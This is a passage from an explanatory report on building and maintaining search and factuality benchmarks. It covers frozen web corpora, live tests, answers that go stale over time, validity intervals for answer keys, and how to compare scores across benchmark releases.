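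Some link rot may also not show up in these figures. If a question writer's original page had disappeared but o3 found another page that supported the same clue, the question was still kept.

The collection also needed pages that could mislead an agent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded the Google results for each query. After the team removed duplicates, the corpus had 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 documents with evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 distractors.

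### What a fixed collection makes visible

With the documents fixed, a researcher can change only one part of a search system. Chen and colleagues did this with the retriever, the software that picks documents for a query. BM25, a classic retriever, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts texts into lists of numbers and uses these to find texts with similar meanings. In August 2025, replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. GPT-5 also found 79% of the labelled evidence instead of 62%, with slightly fewer searches.

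On the live web, an experimenter could compare two search engines but couldn't give them the same set of pages or count the evidence they missed. The labelled evidence in a frozen copy also allows a test without any searching. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions when it searched with BM25 and 93.5% when it was given all the labelled evidence.

A frozen corpus also lets researchers delete evidence, which nobody can do on the live web. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers removed every supporting document from BrowseComp-Plus and had agents search the rest. Six models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The paper concludes that agents often guess first and use search to confirm the guess. That may be true, but BrowseComp-Plus includes the remaining pages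 as deliberate distractors, so they may have led the models away from correct answers.

The 2025 scores are now well out of date. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (*CORE*, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in November 2026 with three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs an agent's searches and decides how much text to pass back. All three searched the same index of passages, but the team's own harness, also called CORE, re-ranked the results.

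| Collection | Documents | Questions | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 84.7% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia, November 2023 | 6.1 million | 232 | 30.2% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| ClimbMix | 553 million | 57 | 50.9% | 56.1% | 68.4% |

Changing only the harness moved the score on BrowseComp-Plus by ten points. A score of 94.9% on the original collection leaves little room to tell good systems apart. The two larger collections leave more room, but each uses a different set of questions, so the rows don't show the effect of size alone. GPT-5.4 did better on ClimbMix than on the Wikipedia copy, even though ClimbMix is about 90 times as large. ClimbMix has only 57 questions, and CORE answered seven more of them correctly than OpenResearcher did.

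### Freezing the rest of the test

Comparable scores require a fixed judge as well as fixed documents. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, the official ranking, originally used GPT-4.1 to judge answers. The organisers worried that OpenAI might withdraw that model, so they added Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download and keep. The two judges gave slightly different scores to the same GPT-5 runs: 55.9% and 57.6% with BM25, and 70.1% and 71.7% with the better retriever.

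*Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) follows the official protocol with Qwen3-32B as the judge, but other papers from 2026 use different judges. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses GPT-4o, *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) uses GPT-5.1, and Vuong and colleagues use GPT-5.5. A difference of one or two points between papers could easily come from the choice of judge.

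The agent's software, or harness, can matter far more. In Tevatron's published leaderboard data, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 44.1% in August 2025 and 57.0% in December, with the same corpus, retriever and judge. The data don't include a reason for the rise, but the average number of searches per question went from 18 to 42, so the organisers probably changed the harness or its limits. Anyone who wants to repeat a result has to store the harness, its settings and the judge along with the documents.

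The computation required is another obstacle. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) reports results on only 100 of the 830 questions, because each one requires a long agent run and then a judge. With 100 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### How artificial is the search?

Every page in BrowseComp-Plus is there because it supports an answer or because a search for part of a question turned it up. An agent never has to get past the millions of unrelated pages on the real web. Chen and colleagues checked whether this matters by adding general web pages until the collection had 9.8 million documents. (They call this roughly ten times the original size, but by their own counts it is nearly 98 times.)

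They conclude that the larger corpus didn't change the ranking of retrievers or agents. The better retriever stayed ahead, but by much less. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% using the better retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% using BM25. The team tested only two agents, and neither scored above 11%, so the test is weak evidence about today's strong agents.

A more realistic approach is to use a large collection built for another purpose. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used ClimbMix, which NVIDIA assembled for training language models. They broke each BrowseComp-Plus question into separate facts, looked for evidence of every fact in ClimbMix, and searched for rival answers that would also fit. Only 80 of the 830 questions passed, and 37 of those kept their original wording. Evidence was often missing, and some questions had inaccurate clues. A question could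 also fail because the team's search software, BM25, missed evidence that was there.

Zhong and colleagues had the same problem with a web crawl from 2022. They took its 100 largest English-language websites, with 18.4 million pages, and gave each site an agent that answers outside requests. This imitates a web in which publishers no longer let anyone read their pages directly. They could keep only questions whose evidence was in the crawl, which left 53 short-answer questions. With that few, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

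Researchers can build a collection around the questions and get an unusually tidy search problem, or they can use an independent collection and lose most of the questions. Unless the aim is to compare retrievers on a tight budget, the independent collection seems worth the loss because it is less likely to favour whatever tool originally found the evidence.

Any stored collection will lack some pages that would have helped. Suppose a corpus contains the Velmouth port authority's page but not the coastguard's list of lights. An agent that sensibly looks for the list finds nothing, though the same plan would have worked on the web. In BrowseComp-Plus, missing pages could also leave a wrong gold answer undetected, because o3 was given the answer and looked for pages that supported it. Pages that contradicted the answer were included only if the distractor searches happened to find them.

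Incomplete labels can also make the share of labelled documents found a poor measure of whether an agent found enough evidence. On ClimbMix, GPT-5.4 with the CORE harness found only 20% of the labelled evidence but answered 68% of the questions, because many documents state the same facts.

### Old answers and familiar questions

A frozen copy of the web becomes outdated as the world changes. As in a supplied-text test, an agent that follows an old page gets credit for an outdated answer, and one that gives the current answer may be marked wrong. The test still works for comparing search methods, but the score measures only whether agents can find what was true when the researchers collected the pages.

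Shen and colleagues use a frozen collection well in their test on scientific literature, which has 2,536 queries and 570,000 papers. They gave each query that lacked a latest publication date the date of the newest paper in its answer list, so a paper from a later year can't become a better answer that the grader doesn't know about. The same query always returns the same papers in the same order, so any difference between two runs must come from the agent.

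A frozen copy can also include outdated pages deliberately. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 100 report-writing tasks a separate set of web pages. Each set mixes pages that support the right conclusions with irrelevant pages and pages the team had confirmed to be outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. An agent that can't recognise an outdated page will do badly, as it would on the real web. The largest sets average only 465 pages, though, so finding the right page is much easier than on the web. The team chose the 100 tasks from 280 candidates, discarding 105 that had several plausible readings or no single solution and 75 that were too easy.

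Ishmam and Marino kept the facts fixed and varied the websites. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most of them modelled on archived pages from different periods of the web, and used the same 231 tasks throughout. Some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and a newer one has pop-up advertisements. Agents trained on a single design did poorly on the others. Keeping the design fixed and updating the facts would be more useful for testing factuality, but none of these tests does that.

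Models also become familiar with published questions. In Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, answered 52.5% of the 80 surviving BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory and 85.0% with search. On the older HotpotQA, it answered 89.7% from memory and 94.6% with search. A high score on HotpotQA is therefore now very weak evidence that a model can search well.

This doesn't prove that the questions leaked into the training data, since a model may answer from general knowledge. Only 46% of the 80 questions kept their original wording, so the model must have answered some revised ones too, though it could have matched those to the originals. Whatever the cause, results from a frozen test should always include scores both with and without search.

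Publishing a frozen corpus also redistributes other people's pages, on a much larger scale than saving one source does. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues avoid this by releasing only document numbers, while the text of ClimbMix comes from its own distributor. If that distributor withdrew the collection, the numbers, like dead links, would no longer lead to the text.

### The case for live tests

In *DR-Arena*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to frozen tests because outdated gold answers penalise agents that find newer evidence, and because models may memorise questions that stay in use for years.

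Their alternative is to write new questions from current web pages. A program picks a topic from Google Trends, finds an informative page about it, and downloads that page and the pages it links to. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes a question and a marking scheme from the text. Two agents answer the question, and Gemini compares their answers. If neither is clearly better, Gemini makes the next question harder and aims it at the losing agent's weakness.

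The main evidence for this design is that its ranking of six agents nearly matches one based on people's votes. Only fifth and sixth place are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. BrowseComp's correlation with the human ranking was 0.76 on five of the same agents. With so few agents, though, a single swap changes the correlation a lot. The order of second to sixth place in the human ranking could also partly be chance, since those five agents are within 17 points of each other, while the leader is 59 points ahead of second.

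Tests designed to stay current don't always match human preferences either. In the same comparison, two other such tests, LiveResearchBench and LiveSearchBench, had rank correlations of −0.63 and −0.11 with human preferences, on four agents each.

Gao and colleagues used the same 30 sets of downloaded pages for every pair of agents in DR-Arena to keep the comparison fair, so the benchmark isn't fully live. The agents searched the current web, but Gemini graded them against the saved text. If a page changed between the download and an agent's search, the agent could lose for giving the newer fact, which is the problem the design was meant to remove. This problem would be smaller than in a years-old benchmark, because the saved pages are recent.

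As a compromise, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They dropped facts likely to change within that period. No model answered even 2% of the questions from memory. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though people needed about as much effort for both. Later models will train on pages from those 90 days and be able to answer from memory, so somebody has to keep writing new questions.

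The builders of frozen tests mostly accept that freezing the web makes a test less realistic. Vuong and colleagues concede that a fixed collection doesn't capture how varied and changeable the web is, and Xie and colleagues describe a basic tension between realism and repeatability. Which matters more depends on the claim. Researchers need a frozen corpus to show that one retriever or harness is better than another, but they need a live test, reported with its date, to show that an agent gives people correct answers today.

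Running both tests also helps explain why a score changed. Say the agent that fell from 60% to 54% on the live test gets 80% on a frozen corpus in both March and September, with the same harness and judge. Then the agent probably hasn't changed, though it could have, because companies sometimes update a model without renaming it. The six-point drop must then come from the web, the search engine, blocked pages, stale gold answers or ordinary variation between runs. If the frozen score had instead fallen to 74% in September, the organisers should look at the agent first.

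## How can answers be updated while scores stay comparable?

A frozen test deliberately keeps its old answers, but a benchmark meant to measure whether models are right today has to replace them. Every replacement makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Benchmark builders have five main ways to handle this.

Benchmark builders can limit their questions to those whose answers should never change, such as the year Velmouth's first lighthouse opened. SimpleQA has this rule. Such questions measure knowledge of settled facts, and the rule fails when someone misjudges what is settled.

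Benchmark maintainers can put a date in the question, such as "How many lighthouses did the Port of Velmouth operate on March 12, 2024?" The answer stays "four" even after the port closes one. The date has to be exact, because a question about 2025 would have two correct answers if the port closed a lighthouse that year. Over time, a dated question becomes a history question, and a model that gets it right in 2030 may be wrong about the current number. It also tests the additional skill of matching facts to dates. Orange's *TimeStress* measures this skill by checking whether a model assigns a correct answer, such as Barack Obama as US president in 2011, a higher probability with the right date than with a wrong one.

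A benchmark can also store the date in a question's record instead of its wording. *CRAG* (2024) includes questions such as when the Lakers play "tonight", and its gold answers are correct as of when the annotators searched the web. These questions sound more natural than ones that say "as of 2023". But anyone who runs the test later has to tell the model which date "tonight" refers to, or a correct answer about the current day's game will count as wrong.

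Builders can also replace the answers regularly. This measures current knowledge most directly, but scores from March and September then depend on different answer keys. If the builders overwrite the old answers, nobody can recalculate the March score.

Owners can also store each answer with its validity interval, the dates between which it is true. The Velmouth record would give "four" until June 30, 2025 and "three" from July 1, so the owner could grade a response for a date in either period. This option takes the most work, and it fails when no source gives the date of the change.

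### FreshQA and RealTime QA

*FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four equal groups. The first group has answers that almost never change, the second has answers that change over several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers), and the third has answers that usually change within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). The fourth group contains questions with false premises. A question can move between groups. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would join the fast-changing group if Musk remarried.

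The team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. This saves a lot of work, because stable answers, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II kept, don't need weekly checks. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) have since built a dataset that classifies questions by how often their answers change, which could help benchmark owners choose review dates.

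The project's page, FreshLLMs, promises updates "weekly or upon request". A later copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms lists 54 dated versions over the 62 weeks from February 2024 to May 2025, with the longest gap nearly seven weeks. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the version from September 30, 2025, and Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code* lists a version dated November 24, 2025. There is no clear sign of a newer version as of early December 2026, so updates may well have stopped.

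The dated versions let anyone regrade an old response with the answers from that week. Each row gives an "effective year" and up to ten accepted wordings of the current answer, but no validity interval or earlier answers. A researcher has to compare the spreadsheets to find the previous answer and roughly when it expired. Vu and colleagues encourage people to test on the latest version, soon after its release. That is good advice for measuring current knowledge, but two papers that follow it and are published a few months apart will have used different answers.

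*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) replaced its questions every week. It took about 30 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes by CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*, posted them each Saturday and accepted submissions until the next set appeared. Between June 2022 and June 2023, GPT-3 answered 66.5% of the questions correctly with Google search, 44.9% without retrieval and 43.9% with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the gap confirms that most of the questions needed recent news.

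In the first six weeks, accuracy held up when the search took place within about 24 hours of the questions appearing, then fell substantially. Kasai and colleagues therefore consider a later comparison fair only if the new system is limited to data available while submissions were open. A model trained on later data can't meet this condition, so a 2026 model can't be fairly compared with the 2022 results.

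RealTime QA also seems to have stopped being updated. In December 2024, *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported that RealTime QA had "barely been updated recently". Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page now holds 7,877 items with responses from 94 systems. It classes the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that top scores are too high to separate good systems. The responses are more useful than a table of totals, because anyone who finds a wrong label can regrade them.

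*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) stores a program with each question instead of an answer. At test time, the program works out which date "yesterday" or "tomorrow" means, opens a particular website and extracts the answer. This suits facts that change daily. However, a redesign of the website can break the program, and if the site closes, the benchmark's owner loses the answer key as well as the evidence. The owner also has to save the answer from every run, or nobody can check old scores.

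### Using Wikidata's dates

Wikidata is a collaboratively edited database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, often with start and end dates. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) uses those dates to grade models' answers. For Cristiano Ronaldo's football club, it retrieves Al-Nassr (from 2023), Manchester United (2021–2022), Juventus (2018–2021) and so on. It then grades "Al-Nassr" as correct, "Juventus" as outdated, and "Lakers", which isn't on the list, as irrelevant.

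They tested 24 models on 130 facts about national leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of large organisations. These are four of the results.

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Llama-3 Instruct (2024) | 76% | 14% | 10% |

An ordinary score would show only that ChatGPT got 43% of the facts wrong. The extra category shows that about four fifths of the wrong answers had once been true, so newer information would have helped more than preventing invented answers.

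The percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three ways and counted a fact as correct if any of the three responses was current. They also graded all the models, including those released in 2024, against answers retrieved on December 18, 2023. This keeps the models comparable, but a 2024 model that correctly named a prime minister who took office that January would have been graded "irrelevant".

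A model can also give the current answer by accident. When Vu and colleagues were writing, *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series, but it had also won in 2020, so a model with no information newer than that win could have been right. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to also ask the model for the date its answer became true. Graduate students checked 1,000 responses from eight models. They agreed with only 67% of the "correct" marks given by DyKnow's method, but with 98% when the start date was tested too. The "incorrect" marks remained unreliable, with agreement rising only from 32% to 58%.

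AntiLeakBench uses the dates in Wikidata to generate new questions. For each subject and property, a program sorts the values by start date and looks for a change after the model's training cutoff. For example, Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami produces a question about which team he belongs to. The program then searches the Wikipedia article's revision history for a version saved after the move whose summary names both Messi and the new club, and uses that version as the passage. Nobody has to write or check anything to update the benchmark. In a human check, 96.7% of the answers to the simple questions were right.

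The multiple-choice version includes the old answer as an option, and the passage always contains the new one. For Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, the share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5% on later questions, while the share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

Renewing the questions this way keeps them current, but scores from different years are no longer comparable. If one model scores 80% on the 2025 questions and its successor scores 85% on the 2026 ones, the new questions may simply be easier. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which also builds its questions from Wikidata copies, has the same limitation. The models can be compared only if the old ones are run on the new questions too.

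### Comparing versions of a text

Many facts have no dated entry in Wikidata. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found changed facts by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024.

| Step | Sentence pairs or questions left |
|---|---|
| Find sentences that differ between two monthly copies | 3,708,543 |
| Remove spelling corrections, pronoun changes, pure additions and the like | 943,142 |
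| Have a small trained model remove changes that don't affect facts | 133,973 |
| Have a larger model write and check a question with an old and a new answer | 101,253 |

Fewer than 3% of the changed sentences produced a question or a new answer. Some of the discarded additions must have contained new facts, but the low share still suggests that most edits to an encyclopedia do not change existing answers.

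The final row consists of 96,124 new questions and 5,129 new answers to existing ones. By these counts, 2% to 4% of the existing questions needed a new answer each month. These questions were all about facts that had already changed once, so ordinary questions should need updates less often. Ouyang and colleagues keep each replaced answer, with its supporting sentence and a date.

The weak point of HoH is its dates, which are those of the Wikipedia copies and needn't match when a fact changed. For example, it gives Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a British royal office, in the June 2024 copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy, but the appointment may have been made earlier. The problem is clearer with the median income in Otago, New Zealand, which goes from $30,000 to $39,100 between the October and November copies. Incomes surely didn't rise by 30% in a month, so an editor must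 have replaced an old statistic with a newer one. A benchmark's owner would have to look up when each fact changed before using these dates as validity intervals. The time-stamped documents behind *When Facts Change* (2025) may give a better starting point.

Keeping outdated evidence also lets researchers test how models handle it. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from 2024, answered 93.0% of questions correctly when it received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to 81.1%, even though every passage had a date and the model was instructed to give the most recent information.

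### When the updating source is wrong

Automatic updating can also add mistakes to the answer key. *TemporalWiki* (2022) points out that an edit to Wikipedia or Wikidata doesn't prove that the world has changed, since editors also add old facts and delete false ones. According to *EvoWiki* (2024), even a newly updated Wikidata entry may contain outdated information.

*Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023) reports that language models named "Exor" as the parent organisation of the carmaker Ferrari S.p.A., an answer that matched Wikipedia and Ferrari's own report from 2021. Wikidata still listed Ferrari N.V., which the paper calls outdated, so a grader that relied on Wikidata would have marked the models wrong. Under DyKnow's three categories, the answer would have looked even worse, because a value missing from Wikidata counts as irrelevant.

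One safeguard is to require a second source before changing an answer. AntiLeakBench does this by checking Wikidata's claims against Wikipedia. But Wu and colleagues note that Wikidata updates often follow Wikipedia updates, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. An official announcement or a news report would be a better second source for the Velmouth question. Waiting a week or two before accepting an edit would also help, because other editors often undo vandalism and careless changes in that time.

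The source may even shut down, as Freebase, the database behind many older question sets, did in 2015. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes moving one of these sets, WebQuestionsSP, to Wikidata, which required finding up-to-date answers because the answers to most of the questions had changed. Scores from before and after such a move are comparable only on the questions whose answers stayed the same.

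### One record in full

Some recent datasets already store much of what an owner needs. A set of news questions from August 2026 on Hugging Face includes the supporting passage, the article's address and text, and a timestamp for each answer. One of its questions is how many judges of the International Criminal Court the United States has sanctioned in total, and the answer is nine. The question has no date, so the answer will be wrong once the United States sanctions a tenth judge, but the owner can use the timestamp to add a date later.

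A complete record keeps the question fixed and adds a column for each answer. Here is the record for "How many lighthouses does the Port of Velmouth operate?"

| Field | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Four | Three |
| "As of" date | March 12, 2024 | July 14, 2025 |
| True from | Unknown, before March 12, 2024 | July 1, 2025 |
| True until | June 30, 2025 | Still true when last checked, December 1, 2026 |
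| Supporting passage | "The port operates four lighthouses." | "The port has operated three lighthouses since the North Light closed on June 30, 2025." |
| Snapshot address | Archived copy from March 12, 2024 | Archived copy from July 14, 2025 |
| Hash of the saved file | Begins 9f3c | Begins 41d8 |
| Page revision number | 17 | 23 |
| Reason for the change | First entry | The port closed a lighthouse |

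Few websites number their revisions as Wikipedia does. When a site doesn't, the revision number field stays empty and the snapshot identifies the version. The "last checked" date matters because an interval with no end date looks current no matter how long ago someone checked it.

With this record, a grader can mark the answer "four" as current, outdated, or never true. It is current in a test run in May 2024 and outdated in one run in December 2026, because the port closed a lighthouse in between. If instead no lighthouse closed, and the port changed the number in 2025 because its old page had wrongly counted a retired lightship, then "four" was never true. In that case, the owner should withdraw the first answer instead of giving it an end date, extend the interval for "three" back in time, and regrade the tests from 2024 as well.

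The record needs a reason for each change, because the port's edit from four to three could look the same whether the world changed or someone corrected a mistake. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) sorts 327,000 changes between two copies of Wikidata into types such as replacement, archival and the addition of a new entity. Those labels are useful for automatic updating, but a benchmark's owner also needs to know which of the two reasons explains a replacement.

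If a model answers "six", which matches no answer in the record, the grader should mark it "not in the record". It could mark it "never true" only if the record covered the port's whole history. This record doesn't, because the start date of its first answer is unknown, and Velmouth may have had six lighthouses in 1900.

The owner should also keep the date of every edit to the record. Database designers distinguish when a fact was true from when somebody entered it. With both dates, a researcher can exactly reproduce a score published in 2024 by using the answer key as it was then, including any mistakes, and then recalculate the score with the corrected answers.

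### Comparing scores across releases

Suppose the owner of a closed-book benchmark with 1,000 questions changes 60 gold answers between the 2024 and 2026 releases because the facts have changed. A developer tested model A in 2025 with the 2024 answers, and tests its successor, model B, with the 2026 answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 940 unchanged questions | 580 | 580 |
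| Gives the old answer on the 60 changed questions | 12 | 6 |
| Gives the new answer on the 60 changed questions | 36 | 36 |
| Score with the 2024 answers | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Score with the 2026 answers | 61.6% | 61.6% |

The developer reports that the score has risen from 59.2% to 61.6%. But model A's saved responses also score 61.6% with the 2026 answers, so the entire gain of 2.4 points comes from relabelling. (The bias formula gives the same figure, with 6% of the labels stale.)

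In a closed-book test, the saved responses are enough for this check. In a live-search test, the organisers have to run the old model again, because the web has changed too. If the developer has withdrawn model A and nobody saved its individual responses, nobody can tell from its total of 59.2% how it did on the changed questions. A release should therefore include each model's response to every question.

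If the changed questions are in doubt, the models can still be compared on the unchanged ones. Both models get 580 of the 940 unchanged questions right, or 61.7%. The owner should report this figure separately with each release, along with the number of questions it covers. That number will shrink over time, and the remaining questions will tend to be about stable facts, so the figure will gradually reflect a narrower range of facts.

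Unchanged questions are also the most likely to have leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models (those with only their initial training) on 20 benchmarks. Some of the models wrote out complete test questions and answers that weren't in their input. The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong but keeps it in the total. This is strict, because a model might have known some of those answers anyway, but a gain that disappears under this rule is poor evidence of better knowledge.

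A change log should list every changed answer with the reason for the change, because the reason determines how to regrade old results. If the old answer was wrong from the start, every model should be regraded with the new one. If the old answer was correct until the world changed, which answer to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a chatbot today should grade both models with today's answers, even though this puts the older model at a disadvantage. Someone who wants to know which model learned more from its training data should grade both with the answers from a date before both models' training cutoffs. Recording each answer's validity interval, the period during which it was correct, allows the same responses to be graded either way.

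LayerLens, a company that publishes benchmark results, describes a partial solution on its *Data freshness* page. It gives each change in a benchmark's method a new version number, keeps the old scores alongside the new ones, and attaches a warning to any score more than a year old. A year is reasonable for slow-changing facts but much too long for prices or sports results.

### Who pays for upkeep, and when to stop

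Maintaining questions takes more work than writing them. Vu and colleagues paid freelancers a one-time $2 for each example, but the updates then required someone's attention nearly every week. The project's page thanks five people by name for helping with them. For RealTime QA, the researchers prepared the weekly questions themselves. Both projects depended on a few people continuing to do work that rarely leads to a new paper.

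Software can do much of the searching. At the six cents per question reported for *When Benchmarks Age*, looking up 600 answers every week would cost about $1,900 a year. But roughly one in ten of the answers the software found was wrong, so people might have to check about 60 false alarms a week. Review dates would reduce that number considerably, since most questions wouldn't be due in a given week.

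The companies that quote benchmark scores in their announcements are the obvious ones to pay for maintenance, but they have an interest in the results, so they could fund an outside group that controls the answers and publishes the change log. A cheaper option is to maintain fewer questions. Two hundred well-maintained questions are more useful for measuring current knowledge than 5,000 that nobody has checked for three years, although the smaller set has a larger margin of error.

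A benchmark's owner should stop reporting new scores as measures of current knowledge once stale labels could explain the differences between models. By the bias formula, stale labels on a share d of the questions can shift the gap between two models by up to 2d. If the leading models are three points apart, stale labels on 1.5% of the questions could account for the whole gap. The real effect will usually be smaller, but an owner can't tell how much smaller without checking the labels.

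Saturation, leaks and the loss of the source that supplied its updates are also good reasons to retire a benchmark. The owner should post the date of the last review on the project's page, so that people don't have to work out from scattered copies whether the updates have stopped, as they do with FreshQA. The questions, old answers and models' responses should stay online with that date attached, because researchers can still use them to study what models got right and wrong about the world at that time.
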